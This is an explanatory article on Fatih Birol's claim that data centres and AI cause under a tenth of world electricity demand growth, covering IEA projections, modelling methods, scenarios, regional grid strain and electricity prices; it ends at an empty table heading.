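# Fatih Birol on AI as one of several causes of rising electricity demand

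## 2024: Birol announces an age of electricity and calls AI a minor cause

Fatih Birol, the executive director of the International Energy Agency (IEA), argues that the world has entered an "age of electricity", a period in which electricity use grows much faster than total energy use. He says artificial intelligence is one cause of that growth, but a smaller one worldwide than factories, air conditioners or electric cars. Birol presented the argument in October 2024. Harvey (2026) reported in *Cop31* that he was still using the phrase in November 2026, while the United Nations climate summit was considering a pledge on electrification, the replacement of directly burned fuel with electricity.

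### Birol and the IEA

Birol is a Turkish economist, born in Ankara in 1958. He studied power engineering in Istanbul and took a doctorate in energy economics in Vienna, where he also worked for OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. He joined the IEA as a junior analyst in 1995 and rose to chief economist, in charge of the *World Energy Outlook*, the agency's yearly report on where energy supply and demand are heading. He has led the agency since September 2015.

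The IEA is an intergovernmental body in Paris, founded to protect oil supplies. It still coordinates the release of emergency oil stocks, but it now also works on gas, electricity, renewables and the minerals needed for batteries and cables. In late 2024 it had 31 member countries, most of them rich, and 13 association countries, including China and India. Members and associates together account for over 80% of the world's energy use.

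The IEA's projections are useful to governments because power stations and transmission lines take years to plan and build. A ministry has to act today on the demand it expects ten years from now, and it would struggle to model China's air conditioners or India's factories on its own. Officials and outside specialists also comment on the drafts. Reviewers of the *World Energy Outlook 2024* included people from ExxonMobil, Google, Microsoft and Climate Action Network International.

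### Terawatt-hours, scenarios and two kinds of share

Electricity use on this scale is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A one-kilowatt heater uses one kilowatt-hour of electricity in an hour, and a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. The world used about 26,000 TWh in 2023. A data centre is a building full of servers, storage and cooling equipment, which runs AI and also ordinary digital services. A large one may draw 100 megawatts. At full power all year, it would use a little under 0.9 TWh. The IEA's *What the data centre and AI boom could mean* (2024) compares this to the annual use of about 350,000 to 400,000 electric cars.

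The IEA publishes scenarios that estimate future energy use under given assumptions about government policy and technology costs. The figures behind Birol's argument come from the Stated Policies Scenario, which covers the whole energy system under policies that governments have firmly developed. In a second scenario, governments also meet all their announced climate pledges on time, and in a third, the world reaches net zero emissions by 2050. World electricity demand in 2050 is 50,000 TWh in the first scenario, 60,000 in the second and 66,000 in the third. Demand is higher under stronger climate policy because cars, boilers and industrial processes switch to electricity.

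Much of the disagreement about AI and electricity comes from mixing up two percentages, share of consumption and share of growth. For example, an invented town uses 1,000 units of electricity a year, 10 of them in data centres. Some years later it uses 1,200 units, 30 of them in data centres. The data centres' share of the town's consumption has risen from 1% to 2.5%, while their share of the growth is 20 units out of 200, or 10%. People can make data centres look trivial by quoting their share of consumption, or alarming by saying that their use tripled, but both descriptions omit that 90% of the town's extra demand came from something else.

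Birol's claim is mostly about share of growth in electricity demand, which is the right measure for deciding how many new power stations to build. Data centres account for a larger share of that growth than of total demand.

### The outlook of October 2024

Birol launched the outlook at a press conference in Paris on 16 October 2024. He said that history had already seen an Age of Coal and an Age of Oil, and that "we're now moving at speed into the Age of Electricity". In the full statement, published in the IEA's launch release, *Geopolitical tensions are laying bare fragilities in the global energy system* (2024), he added that the electricity would come increasingly from clean sources. *IEA heralds 'Age of Electricity' and nuclear revival in World Energy Outlook* (Ross, 2024) reports that Birol also wondered at the press conference who the main actors of the new age would be, and pointed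 to the comeback of nuclear power.

The name reflects electricity demand growing faster than overall energy demand. The IEA calculated that since 2010 electricity demand had risen by 2.7% a year and overall energy demand by 1.4%. Two-thirds of the past decade's increase in electricity use came from China, where electricity went from 11% of final consumption (the energy that reaches homes, factories and vehicles) in 2000 to 26% in 2023. The worldwide share was only 20%, and it would reach 23% by 2030 under the Stated Policies Scenario. Birol was therefore describing a trend more than the situation in 2024, when most of the energy people used still reached them as fuel and fossil fuels still generated 60% of the electricity.

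Electricity demand was projected to rise by nearly 1,000 TWh a year between 2023 and 2035, equivalent to adding Japan's demand to the world total every year. *Data centre electricity demand growth* (D'Ambrosio, 2024), a set of slides by an IEA analyst, compares the projected increase of 6,760 TWh over the seven years to 2030 with 4,600 TWh over the previous seven, a pace nearly 50% faster. Emerging and developing economies would account for almost 80% of the growth to 2030, and China alone for over 45%.

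The IEA had also raised its projection for electricity demand in 2035 by 2,200 TWh, or 6%, from the previous year's figure. It attributed the increase to light industry, electric transport, cooling, and data centres and AI. AI was new to that list. *Global electricity demand set to soar, but don’t blame artificial intelligence* (2024), from Breakthrough Energy, reported at least 13 mentions of artificial intelligence in the 2024 outlook and none in the 2023 edition.

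On launch day, Birol posted a list of causes of the growth in electricity demand, which DevelopmentAid reproduces: "EVs, ACs, chips, AI & more". In December 2024, at an IEA conference on energy and AI in Paris, he called the spread of air conditioners the largest driver of electricity consumption, with electric transport another strong driver and data centres a further one, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *IEA projects major shift in global energy demand*. The IEA's commentary also described data centres as "not the dominant driver" of global demand growth in the near term.

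Birol made a more explicit remark in a summary by the news outlet PANews, which the cryptocurrency exchange Binance reposted. He said that AI would add to electricity demand but would not be the main cause of its growth. The remark fits his statements of late 2024, but the repost does not date it. The summary also puts AI's share of the world's electricity use at about 1.5%, which conflicts with the outlook. There, the IEA estimated that all data centres used 1% to 1.3% in 2022, and AI accounted for a small part of that. Someone probably confused AI with data centres. Even for data centres, 1.5% is above the outlook's range, so Birol may well have made the remark later, using newer figures.

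### Why industry, air conditioning and electric vehicles use more electricity

Industry uses more electricity because factories make more goods and because they replace some of the fuel they burn with electricity. The IEA projected that electricity would rise from 22% of industrial energy use in 2023 to 25% in 2030. More than half of the extra electricity would go to industry in China, where the power-intensive manufacture of clean energy equipment was expanding.

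Electricity can replace fuel much more easily in light industry than in heavy industry. About half of the heat that light industry uses is below 100 degrees Celsius, and heat pumps can supply it at a competitive price. Steel, cement and chemical plants need much higher temperatures, most of the electric alternatives for them are immature, and owners typically keep a plant for at least 25 years before replacing it. This is why the reasons for the upward revision include light industry but not steel.

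Air conditioning grows mainly because more people can afford a unit, but also because hotter weather makes each unit run longer and work harder. At the December conference, Birol contrasted Nigeria, where 5% of households have an air conditioner, with the United States and Japan, where 90% do. The IEA put ownership across emerging and developing economies at just under 0.6 units per household in 2023 and projected that it would rise to close to one by 2035, the level rich countries had already reached.

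The outlook projected that cooling would add over 1,200 TWh of electricity demand by 2035, more than the entire Middle East used in 2024. More than 90% of the growth in cooling would come from emerging and developing economies. Cooling also strains grids more than steadier uses with the same yearly total, because people in a hot city turn on their air conditioners at the same time.

Electric vehicles are the clearest example of electrification because they replace petrol with electricity. About a fifth of new cars sold worldwide in 2024 were electric. In the Stated Policies Scenario, that share was projected to approach half by 2030, enough to displace around 6 million barrels of oil a day. In advanced economies, the IEA's group of mostly rich countries, electric vehicles were projected to account for 40% of the growth in electricity demand to 2035.

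They also help explain why electricity use can grow so much faster than total energy use. A petrol engine loses much of its fuel's energy as heat, and an electric motor loses far less, so switching from petrol to electric vehicles raises electricity use but lowers total energy use. Air conditioners and data centres, however, increase both.

### Data centres in the 2024 projections

Between 2010 and 2020 the number of installed servers rose by around 4% a year, yet data centres' electricity use stayed roughly flat because operators improved their cooling and customers moved their work to bigger, more efficient cloud facilities. Then demand for computing began to grow faster than these savings. The IEA estimated that data centres used between 240 and 340 TWh in 2022, excluding data networks and cryptocurrency mining. Even for a year that had already ended, the upper estimate was over 40% above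 the lower one.

The agency projected that data centres would account for less than 10% of the growth in world electricity demand by 2030. Their contribution would be roughly equal to that of desalination, the removal of salt from seawater, and less than a third of that of electric vehicles or space cooling. The comparison with desalination is perhaps the most useful, because almost any single use of electricity looks small next to "industry", which combines thousands of activities.

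The IEA acknowledged the local effects of data centres, which cluster far more tightly than factories or power stations do. It noted in December that they already used 20% of Ireland's electricity. It also called a substantial rise in their consumption inevitable.

How much it would rise was another matter. The agency described its projections as tentative, and gave reasons:

- Data on data centres were sparse, because nobody collects them in the standardised way that statisticians collect figures on, say, power stations.
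- One company, Taiwan Semiconductor, held over 90% of the market for AI-related chips, and a new chip factory takes three to five years to build.
- Chips were becoming more efficient very quickly. Nvidia's Blackwell generation cut energy consumption by around 75% compared with the one before, though cheaper computing can also tempt people to use more of it.
- Grid connections, generating capacity and permits could all hold construction back.

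The IEA judged that data centres could make electricity demand in 2030 differ from the Stated Policies Scenario by as much as 170 TWh. Other uncertainties had larger effects on total world demand. More frequent and intense heat waves would add about 500 TWh in the same year, and stricter efficiency standards for appliances in developing countries would remove 400 TWh.

The 170 TWh margin of error was almost as large as the projected growth in data centre demand, if Xataka On's figures are right. Its *AI Energy Consumption Is Often Overestimated, Officials Say* attributes about 3% of the growth in electricity demand to 2030 to data centres, or some 200 TWh, and 676 TWh to cooling. This agrees with the IEA's statement that data centres would add less than a third of what cooling would. The IEA's global conclusion could still hold, since even 370 TWh would be only 5% to 6% of the increase. But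 the projection was a weak basis for saying how much electricity data centres would use. In 2025 the agency put their share of growth at about a tenth, and its *Energy demand from AI* projected that their consumption would reach 945 TWh by 2030.

Growth in 2024 was in line with the wider projection. The IEA reported in *Growth in global energy demand surged in 2024* (2025) that world electricity use rose by nearly 1,100 TWh in 2024, or 4.3%, almost double the yearly average of the past decade. The agency attributed the increase to record temperatures, which raised demand for cooling, and to industry, electric transport, and data centres and AI. Because the record heat added to demand, the 2024 figure is only weak evidence that growth of 1,000 TWh a year had become normal.

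## 2025: The IEA estimates that data centres cause about a tenth of demand growth

In February 2025 Birol addressed about 300 heads of state, ministers and chief executives at the French government's AI Action Summit in Paris. "There is no AI without energy – specifically electricity," he told them, according to the IEA. He expected companies to build thousands of data centres over the next five years. He said many of those projects could be delayed or even cancelled unless governments, technology companies and the energy industry worked together to supply the power.

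In 2024 Birol had mostly talked about the other causes of rising demand. The two positions are compatible because a data centre can open within two or three years, while a new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight, so even a modest addition to world demand can arrive before the grid is ready for it. He also announced that on 10 April the agency would publish a report on energy and AI and launch an observatory to collect data on AI's electricity use.

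In his foreword to that report, the IEA's *Energy and AI*, Birol wrote that AI's electricity demand was growing fast, "even if other sources of demand are growing faster". For factories and air conditioners, "faster" can only mean adding more terawatt-hours, because the IEA expected data centre demand to grow much faster than the rest of demand in percentage terms.

Birol gave AI more prominence in his launch statement. The IEA's *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres* quotes him calling AI "one of the biggest stories in the energy world today". He said data centres would use as much electricity by 2030 as Japan does now, and named the countries where the effects would be strongest. The IEA's executive summary attributed about a tenth of global demand growth to data centres, less than to industrial motors, air conditioning or electric vehicles. The agency left that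 finding out of the launch release, so anyone who read only the release learned that data centres' consumption would double, but not how it compared with other uses.

Claude Turmes, a former energy minister of Luxembourg who had reviewed drafts of the report, criticised the IEA's policy advice more than its figures. He accused Birol and the agency of making "a welcome gift" to the Trump administration and technology companies instead of advising governments on how to regulate data centres (The Next Web, 2025).

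### How the IEA models data centre demand

Few governments require data centre operators to report their electricity use, so the IEA estimates it from the equipment inside the buildings. The method comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the United States and starts with the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year. The IEA took shipment forecasts to 2028 from the market research firm IDC, checked them against other industry data and assumed that the trend would continue after 2028. It then estimated the number of servers in use from shipments and how long owners keep their machines.

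The next step is the average power that a server draws:

power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power

Idle power is what a server draws while doing no useful work, and utilisation is the fraction of its computing capacity in use. For example, a server might draw 1,000 watts at most and 350 watts when idle. It would draw 675 watts in a large cloud facility at 50% utilisation and 480 watts in a company's own server room at 20% utilisation. In the server room, it does 40% as much work as in the cloud facility but uses 71% as much power, which is why moving work into bigger facilities saves electricity.

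The IEA then adds storage and networking equipment and multiplies the result by power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a building's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment. Most of the difference between the two is cooling. The world average was 1.41 in 2024, and the IEA projected that it would fall to 1.29 by 2030. Computing equipment used about 295 TWh in 2024, which gives a total of about 415 TWh for the buildings. In 2030 the equipment would use 733 TWh and the buildings about 945 TWh. Without the improvement in cooling, the 2030 total would be about 90 TWh higher.

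Better chips also limit electricity use, but the IEA expected them to help less in AI than in ordinary computing. AI mostly runs on accelerated servers, which contain graphics processors or similar chips. Operators already keep these servers busy, so there is little idle power left to save. The servers are also getting bigger, and one with eight AI chips can draw more than 10 kilowatts, compared with less than 2 kilowatts for one with two chips. The IEA expected accelerated servers to still make up less than 10% of all servers in 2030.

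The projection uses shipment forecasts that allow for constraints on production. The IEA also examined grid connections and shortages of transformers and gas turbines, and estimated that about 20% of the data centre capacity it expected by 2030 was at risk of delay. The projected 945 TWh includes that capacity.

Because the IEA starts from shipments, it does not have to forecast how many questions people will ask a chatbot. It did check whether people could plausibly use so much computing. It estimated that 100 TWh would be enough for a language model to generate 4,250 trillion words (roughly 1,450 a day for every person on Earth) or for a video model to generate about 950 million hours of footage. It considered demand on that scale plausible once text, images and video were added together.

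The method depends heavily on the industry's own sales expectations, and it applies estimates of how American servers operate to the whole world. Even the 2024 figure is a modelled estimate. The data company S&P Global's estimate for 2025 is about 60% higher than the IEA's, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). Cryptocurrency mining, which S&P counts and the IEA leaves out, may explain almost two-thirds of the gap. Projections differ far more. IEA 4E's *Data Centre Energy Use*, a review of published models, found estimates for 2030 ranging from just over 200 TWh to nearly 8,000 TWh. The highest exceeds the IEA's expected growth in the entire world's demand.

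### An increase of 530 TWh

In the Base Case, the IEA's central projection, data centres' electricity consumption rises from about 415 TWh in 2024 to about 945 TWh in 2030. Their share of the world total rises from 1.5% to just under 3%.

The increase is 530 TWh, which is under a tenth of the growth in world demand only if that growth exceeds 5,300 TWh over the six years, or about 880 TWh a year. This looks likely. Demand grew by nearly 1,100 TWh in 2024, and the IEA's *Strong growth in electricity demand is heralding a new Age of Electricity*, published in February 2025, forecast a further 3,500 TWh over the three years to 2027. If that forecast is right, demand would need to grow by only 600 TWh a year over the following three years. A long recession could still push the data centres' share above a tenth, even if they used no more electricity than the IEA expected.

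Gabbatiss (2025), in *AI*, an article for the climate website Carbon Brief, puts data centres' share of demand growth at 8%, so "about a tenth" is a generous rounding. The 8% figure implies total growth of around 6,600 TWh. The share is still about double that of the previous decade, when data centres added about 250 TWh, or around 4% of growth.

All of these figures include ordinary digital services such as email. AI's share is harder to isolate because operators often do not know what their customers' machines are used for, so the IEA used accelerated servers as a proxy for AI. These servers consumed 15% of data centres' electricity in 2024 and account for almost half of the projected increase to 2030. Ordinary servers account for about 20% of the increase, and cooling, storage, networking and other equipment account for the rest.

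Almost half of 530 TWh is about 250 TWh, or a little under 4% of the growth in world demand. This excludes the electricity used to cool and connect the AI servers. If AI accounts for the same share of growth in cooling and networking as it does in servers, around 70%, its total rises to about 370 TWh, or between 5% and 6% of world growth.

Accelerated servers are an imperfect stand-in for AI, since some AI runs on ordinary servers and some accelerated servers do other scientific work. Alex de Vries, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, thinks the IEA's 15% is too low and called the report "a bit vague" about AI, according to Scientific American's *Data Centers Will Use Twice as Much Energy by 2030*. He may be right, but even if AI caused the whole increase in data centres' consumption, it would account for only 8% of the growth in world demand.

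### The uses that grow more

The IEA ranked the main uses of electricity by how many terawatt-hours each would add between 2024 and 2030, and did the same for the previous decade. Gabbatiss gives four of the increases to 2030: 1,936 TWh for industry as a whole, 838 for electric vehicles, 651 for air conditioning and 530 for data centres. Heavy industry is below data centres in the IEA's ranking, so it would add less than 530 TWh and the rest of industry more than 1,400.

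| Use of electricity | Rank by growth, 2014–2024 | Rank by growth, 2024–2030 | Increase, 2024–2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry other than heavy industry | 1 | 1 | over 1,400 |
| Electric transport | 6 | 2 | 838 |
| Appliances | 2 | 3 | between 651 and 838 |
| Air conditioning | 3 | 4 | 651 |
| Data centres | 7 | 5 | 530 |
| Heating of rooms and water | 5 | 6 | under 530 |
| Heavy industry | 4 | 7 | under 530 |

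Data centres therefore rank fifth, behind household and office appliances and the three causes that the IEA usually names. The gap between their annual growth in demand and that of air conditioning is also narrowing. Over the previous decade, air conditioning added about 70 TWh a year and data centres 25. In the projection to 2030, air conditioning adds about 108 TWh a year and data centres 88.

China helps explain why industry is so far ahead. In its February forecast, the IEA estimated that Chinese factories making solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles used more than 300 TWh in 2024, as much electricity as Italy. China's data centres used just over 100 TWh. Industry accounted for almost half of the growth in Chinese electricity demand between 2022 and 2024. Making those three products accounted for a third of industry's share, or around a sixth of total growth. Data centres accounted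 for about 3%, although projections by Chinese institutions implied that their share could reach 6% by 2027.

Electric vehicles thus raise electricity demand both when they are made and when they are charged. Factories that make solar panels or batteries for power grids also add to demand. Some of the industrial growth in Birol's argument therefore comes from making equipment for the age of electricity.

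### Lift-Off, High Efficiency and Headwinds

The IEA also modelled three alternatives to the Base Case and extended all four scenarios to 2035. It called the later figures exploratory because information about planned data centres covers only a few years ahead.

| Case | Consumption in 2030 (TWh) | Increase from 2024 to 2030 (TWh) | Consumption in 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | 669 | 253 | 707 |
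| High Efficiency | 792 | 376 | 972 |
| Base Case | 946 | 530 | 1,193 |
| Lift-Off | 1,264 | 848 | 1,719 |

In the Headwinds Case, companies struggle to make money from AI and investors pull back, while local bottlenecks delay construction. Data centres' electricity consumption levels off at around 700 TWh after 2030. People keep using more digital services, but more efficient equipment offsets most of the added electricity use.

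In the High Efficiency Case, demand for AI and other services is the same as in the Base Case, but meeting it takes less electricity. Developers write more efficient software and match the size of an AI model to the task, and operators install more specialised chips. The case also makes the very strong assumption that companies move nearly all their computing out of their own server rooms, which cuts the electricity use of company-run data centres from 106 TWh in 2024 to 10 TWh by 2030.

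The Lift-Off Case combines faster adoption of AI with a supply chain that can produce enough advanced chips. Developers build where power is available, and many generate their own electricity on site, partly from natural gas, with the grid as a backup. Data centres use 4.4% of the world's electricity in 2035.

Birol's general claim still holds in the Lift-Off case, where Gabbatiss puts data centres' share of demand growth at around 12%, so nearly nine-tenths comes from other sources. But the ranking changes. Data centres add 848 TWh by 2030, which is well above the 651 TWh for air conditioning and also more than appliances add. It is level with the 838 TWh for electric vehicles, since the estimates are too rough for a difference of 10 TWh to be meaningful. Only industry clearly adds more, with over twice as much.

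The comparison with air conditioning looks similar for 2035. Data centres add about 1,300 TWh by then under Lift-Off, slightly more than the roughly 1,200 TWh the 2024 outlook projected for cooling. In the Base Case they add under 800 TWh.

The IEA did not say how likely each case was. Lift-Off depends on several favourable conditions occurring together. In its 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA judged that bottlenecks had made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but that higher growth was still possible after 2030.

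### Broad categories and fast growth

The ranking compares one type of building with the whole of industry. Even the industrial motors in the IEA's summary drive pumps, fans and conveyor belts in everything from bakeries to car plants. If the IEA divided industry into small enough branches, data centres would rise from fifth place to fourth, behind electric transport, appliances and air conditioning. They already add more to demand growth than all the world's heavy industry, including steel and cement.

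This criticism of industry's first-place ranking is fair, but it applies less well to electric vehicles, a fairly narrow category that still adds over 300 TWh more than data centres in the Base Case. Air conditioners are also one kind of machine with one purpose, though they are spread across many millions of homes and offices. The "data centres" category is itself broader than it seems, since it combines AI with most of the internet.

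The best reply is to rely on the share of growth instead of the ranking, because the share doesn't depend on how the IEA groups the other uses. Data centres account for 8% of the growth in the Base Case, so a government that planned only for AI would fail to plan for most of the power stations it needed. Birol's comparisons with cars and air conditioners make the point easier to picture, but they are less reliable than the percentage.

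Growth rates are a more serious problem for Birol's view. In the Base Case, data centres' electricity consumption grows by around 15% a year to 2030, more than four times as fast as all other demand. If that gap continued, data centres would eventually account for most demand, so a small share now could be a poor guide to the 2030s.

Up to 2030 the figures support Birol, because the 8% already includes the rapid growth. Data centres start at 1.5% of consumption, so their use can more than double in six years and still add less than electric vehicles do. After 2030 the argument depends on data centre growth slowing. The IEA expected data centres to add less than 50 TWh a year between 2030 and 2035, down from around 90 before 2030. If their consumption instead kept growing at 15% a year, it would reach about 1,900 TWh in 2035, above even the Lift-Off Case. That would add around 190 TWh a year,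 roughly a sixth of world growth if total demand kept rising at its 2024 pace.

Growth in data centres' electricity use has slowed before. American data centres almost doubled their use between 2000 and 2005, and people worried about runaway growth. Then the move to bigger, more efficient facilities helped to hold worldwide growth to 3% a year between 2005 and 2015. But the IEA doubted that the same savings were available again. Most of the move out of company server rooms had already happened, AI servers were already highly optimised, and chipmakers were approaching the limits of making transistors smaller. The IEA's forecasts of server shipments ended in 2028, so the Base Case is much stronger evidence that data centres cause less than a tenth of demand growth before 2030 than it is for any claim about the decade after.

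## Late 2025: Why a small global share can be a large local one

Birol launched the next *World Energy Outlook* on 12 November 2025. A year earlier he had said that the world was moving into the age of electricity, and now he said "it has already arrived". In the IEA's *As risks multiply in a world thirsty for energy, diversification and cooperation* (2025), he said that electricity use was no longer growing only in emerging and developing economies, and that "breakneck demand growth from data centres and AI" was helping to push it up in advanced economies too. He described the growth in electricity demand as "spectacular" on a call with reporters, according to *The world isn’t ready for the electricity surge that’s coming, IEA warns* (St. John, 2025).

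The IEA had hardly changed its global estimate. Its *World Energy Outlook 2025* still attributes less than 10% of the growth in world electricity demand between 2024 and 2030 to data centres.

Birol also said that investment in data centres would reach about $580 billion in 2025, more than the $540 billion going into the world's oil supply. The comparison shows where investors expect to make money, but it is a poor guide to energy use. A barrel of oil contains about 1,700 kilowatt-hours of energy, so the roughly 100 million barrels the world uses each day add up to about 62,000 TWh a year, around 150 times the electricity that data centres used in 2024.

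Most of the money buys computing equipment. An AI-focused data centre can draw as much power as an aluminium smelter, but the IEA estimated that the data centre is ten times as capital-intensive. If chips became more expensive, investment would rise without an increase in electricity use. Some of the 2025 spending went into sites that had not opened yet, so total spending is a poor measure of how much electricity data centres used that year.

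### How almost half in America fits with a tenth worldwide

At the launch of *Energy and AI* in April 2025, Birol said data centres would have particularly strong effects in the United States, Japan and Malaysia. The table combines his figures with others from that report and from the November outlook.

| Country or group | Data centres' share of growth in electricity demand to 2030 |
|---|---|
| Japan | more than half |
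| United States | almost half |
| Advanced economies | more than 20% |
| Malaysia | up to 20% |
| China and the European Union | 6% to 10% |
| Emerging and developing economies | about 5% |
| World | under 10% |

The world figure is an average, weighted by how much each group's demand grows. The IEA's 2024 outlook attributed almost 80% of growth to emerging and developing economies, which leaves about 20% for advanced ones. Data centres' share worldwide is then roughly:

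0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%

This matches the share in the Base Case. Data centres in rich countries and in the rest of the world each contribute four percentage points, so they add about as many terawatt-hours in both groups. They make up a larger share of growth in rich countries because everything else adds much less demand there. Electricity demand in those countries had been essentially flat for several decades.

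Most of the other growth is in Asia. The IEA's *Global electricity demand to keep growing robustly through 2026 despite economic headwinds* (2025) attributes 60% of the expected increase over 2025 and 2026 to China and India. But the United States and Europe, together with China, have 82% of the world's data centre capacity. Emerging and developing economies other than China have half of the world's internet users but less than 10% of its data centre capacity, so presumably much of the computing for those users happens abroad.

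The IEA projected that data centres in the United States would use around 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024. If that is almost half of the growth in the country's electricity demand, total growth is roughly 500 TWh. American data centres used about 180 TWh in 2024, or a little over 4% of the country's electricity, according to REGlobal's *Energy for AI*. The country therefore used around 4,300 TWh, and an extra 500 TWh by 2030 means growth of just under 2% a year, compared with about 1% without data centres. The same 240 TWh is less than 4% of the growth in world demand.

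China's data centres would add around 175 TWh of electricity demand, nearly three-quarters as much as America's. But they would account for at most 10% of the growth in China's demand, because the country's total would rise by at least 1,750 TWh.

Data centres can account for a high share of growth in electricity demand because they are growing quickly or because other uses are growing slowly. Japan's figure is probably due largely to weak growth in other uses. If demand from Japanese homes and factories fell, data centres' share of growth could pass 100% without many new ones opening. Malaysia's share is lower, but its new data centres may be harder to supply because developing economies already have to build power stations and lines quickly for other users.

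### Why clusters strain the grid

National figures are averages too. Nearly half of American data centre capacity is in five regional clusters. The IEA found that nearly two-thirds of the data centres under construction or announced worldwide were in regions that already had a cluster. Over half were in or near cities of at least a million people, where the grid already serves large loads. Most were bigger than 200 megawatts.

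According to a 2024 IEA comparison, a 200-megawatt data centre running at full power uses as much electricity in a year as 700,000 to 800,000 electric cars. The cars are much easier for a grid to absorb. Their owners live all over a region and buy them over many years, so the local utility can replace neighbourhood transformers a few at a time. It can also offer cheaper electricity at night to encourage charging when demand is low. Electric cars can overload a street's transformer if everyone plugs in after work, but that is a small, local repair. The data centre takes all its electricity at one point, day and night, including the hours when everyone else's demand peaks. It may need a new substation and high-voltage line before it can open.

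Construction times make this worse, since a data centre can be ready years before a new transmission line. Developers also tend to reserve more grid capacity than they need at first, as Spencer and Singh (2026) explain in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA's follow-up to its 2025 report. Developers install servers gradually and worry that they won't get more capacity later. The reserved but unused capacity can keep a factory or housing development from connecting.

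The chips in an AI data centre work in step, so their power use rises and falls together. The IEA reports repeated swings of more than half of a site's rated server capacity within a second. Without batteries or other equipment to smooth them, these swings can disturb the voltage on the local grid.

Northern Virginia, near Washington, is the world's most important area for data centre development. A new data centre there can wait up to seven years for a grid connection, compared with a United States average of one to three years. Developers keep coming because the area has excellent communications infrastructure. Nearly all the region's planned projects are in or right next to the existing cluster, according to Spencer and Singh.

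So far, giant AI data centres have mostly gone near cities, even though training a model does not require fast responses to users. Spencer and Singh examined 21 large AI sites in the United States, ranging from 600 megawatts to 5 gigawatts, and found that 19 were within 65 kilometres of a city with at least 100,000 people. Many of the finished sites would use far more power than the nearby city.

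Euronews (2026) reports similar trouble in Europe, with long queues for grid connections in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. New data centres in Dublin cannot request a connection until 2028.

### The objection from local effects

People who live near these clusters can reasonably object that the global average is misleading. A household in Virginia pays for power stations and lines in its own region, and rapid growth in Indian air conditioning doesn't lower its bill. *AI Surge Could Mean Grid Strain or Gain, Depending on Policy* (Bonasia, 2025) cites an estimate that prices for some American consumers could rise by up to 10% in the near term. The IEA concedes in its November outlook that "aggregate values do not reveal the full picture".

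The objection is right that the global figure is a poor guide to local planning. A Virginia regulator who planned around a world share of 8% would build far too little. But this does not show that the world share is wrong, and Birol has been open about the difference between global and local shares. He named the most affected countries in April 2025 and singled out advanced economies in November.

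Birol answers that the effects are local and that governments can manage them. At a briefing in April 2025, he said he hoped AI's demand would be met in a "secure way, clean way and affordable way", and that each country would choose its own path, according to e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels*. This is more a hope than an argument, but his agency has produced some evidence for it.

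Grid companies build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. The IEA calculated that if data centres could cut their demand during 0.1% to 1% of the hours in a year (about 9 to 88 hours), existing electricity systems would have room for all the new data centres it expects by 2035. During those hours, a data centre could run on batteries or its own gas turbines, turn down its cooling, or postpone work that isn't urgent.

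Spencer and Singh give three reasons why this rarely happens. Many operators rent out space and cannot tell which of their tenants' computing jobs could wait. Their contracts may also penalise interruptions. Electricity is a small part of a data centre's costs, so letting expensive chips sit idle to save power is usually a bad deal for the owner. They think a faster grid connection would persuade more developers than payments for using less power, which seems right given how long the connection queues are.

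### When data centres raise electricity prices

Extra demand can raise or lower electricity prices, depending mostly on whether the grid has spare capacity. Paying for power stations and networks usually makes up 40% to 60% of an electricity system's cost, and these costs stay much the same however much electricity people use.

Suppose a utility sells a million megawatt-hours a year. It spends $50 million on fixed costs and another $50 for each megawatt-hour it supplies, so electricity costs $100 per megawatt-hour on average. Then a new data centre buys another 200,000 megawatt-hours a year. If the utility can supply it with existing equipment, the average cost falls to about $92, because the same fixed costs are spread over more electricity. If the utility has to spend an extra $20 million a year on new plants and lines, the average rises to about $108.

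Data centres use power steadily, which should help. Their load factor, the ratio of average to peak demand, is typically 75% to 90%. But they often use much less than the capacity they have reserved. A site might reserve 100 megawatts, peak at 50 and average 40. Its load factor is 80%, but the grid company has built for 100 megawatts and sells only 40 on average.

Spencer and Singh compared changes in retail electricity prices and electricity use between 2019 and 2024 and found only a weak relationship. American states where demand grew faster did not generally have larger price increases, while in the European Union prices often rose as demand stagnated or fell. This is some reassurance, but not much for people near a cluster of data centres, because state and national averages can hide the local effects that residents complain about. The comparison also does not adjust for fuel prices or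 taxes, and it ends in 2024, before most of the projected growth in data centres.

The clearest evidence of higher costs comes from PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, including northern Virginia. PJM holds auctions that set what it pays power station owners to be available in a future year. In the two latest auctions, the price reached the maximum regulators allowed. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, identified forecasts of large new data centre loads as a key cause.

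Data centres were not the only cause. New power stations had waited years to connect to the grid, and PJM had reduced the capacity it credited to some gas plants. Monitoring Analytics also criticised PJM for introducing a new auction design before testing it fully. Some of the forecast demand may never appear, because developers often apply in several places for a single project, so customers can end up paying for data centres that nobody builds. PJM's latest forecast for 2026 was lower than the one it made a year earlier.

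In northern Texas, by contrast, prices in March 2026 on contracts for future delivery of electricity were fairly flat through 2030, even though data centre developers in the state have asked for 160 gigawatts of grid connections. That is twice the existing world capacity of large cloud and rented data centres, but many of the requests are probably speculative. Traders apparently expected new solar, wind and battery projects to keep up with demand, or doubted that most of the data centres would be built. Few people trade contracts that far ahead, so the prices are only a rough guide.

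The IEA concluded that data centres do not necessarily raise electricity prices, but can where they grow faster than the grid. That supports Birol's view that the problem is manageable, provided governments act early enough. Virginia regulators have approved a separate rate for customers that need more than 25 megawatts and use it steadily. These customers must commit for a long period, pay for a minimum amount of capacity and pay a fee if they leave, so households are less likely to have to pay for unused lines. The rate takes effect only in January 2027, and the auction prices have already hit their ceiling.

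Other places are trying to make data centres pay more. In Canada, Quebec's electricity company, Hydro-Québec, has proposed charging data centres above 5 megawatts about twice what large customers pay now. Several large technology companies have signed a non-binding pledge with the White House to limit their data centres' effect on other people's bills.

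## 2026: New data and a change of emphasis

In 2024 Birol usually mentioned AI near the end of his list of reasons for rising electricity demand. By January 2026 he mentioned it first, although the IEA's estimate of data centres' share of the growth had hardly changed.

### AI moves up Birol's list

| Date | Occasion | Causes, in the order given |
|---|---|---|
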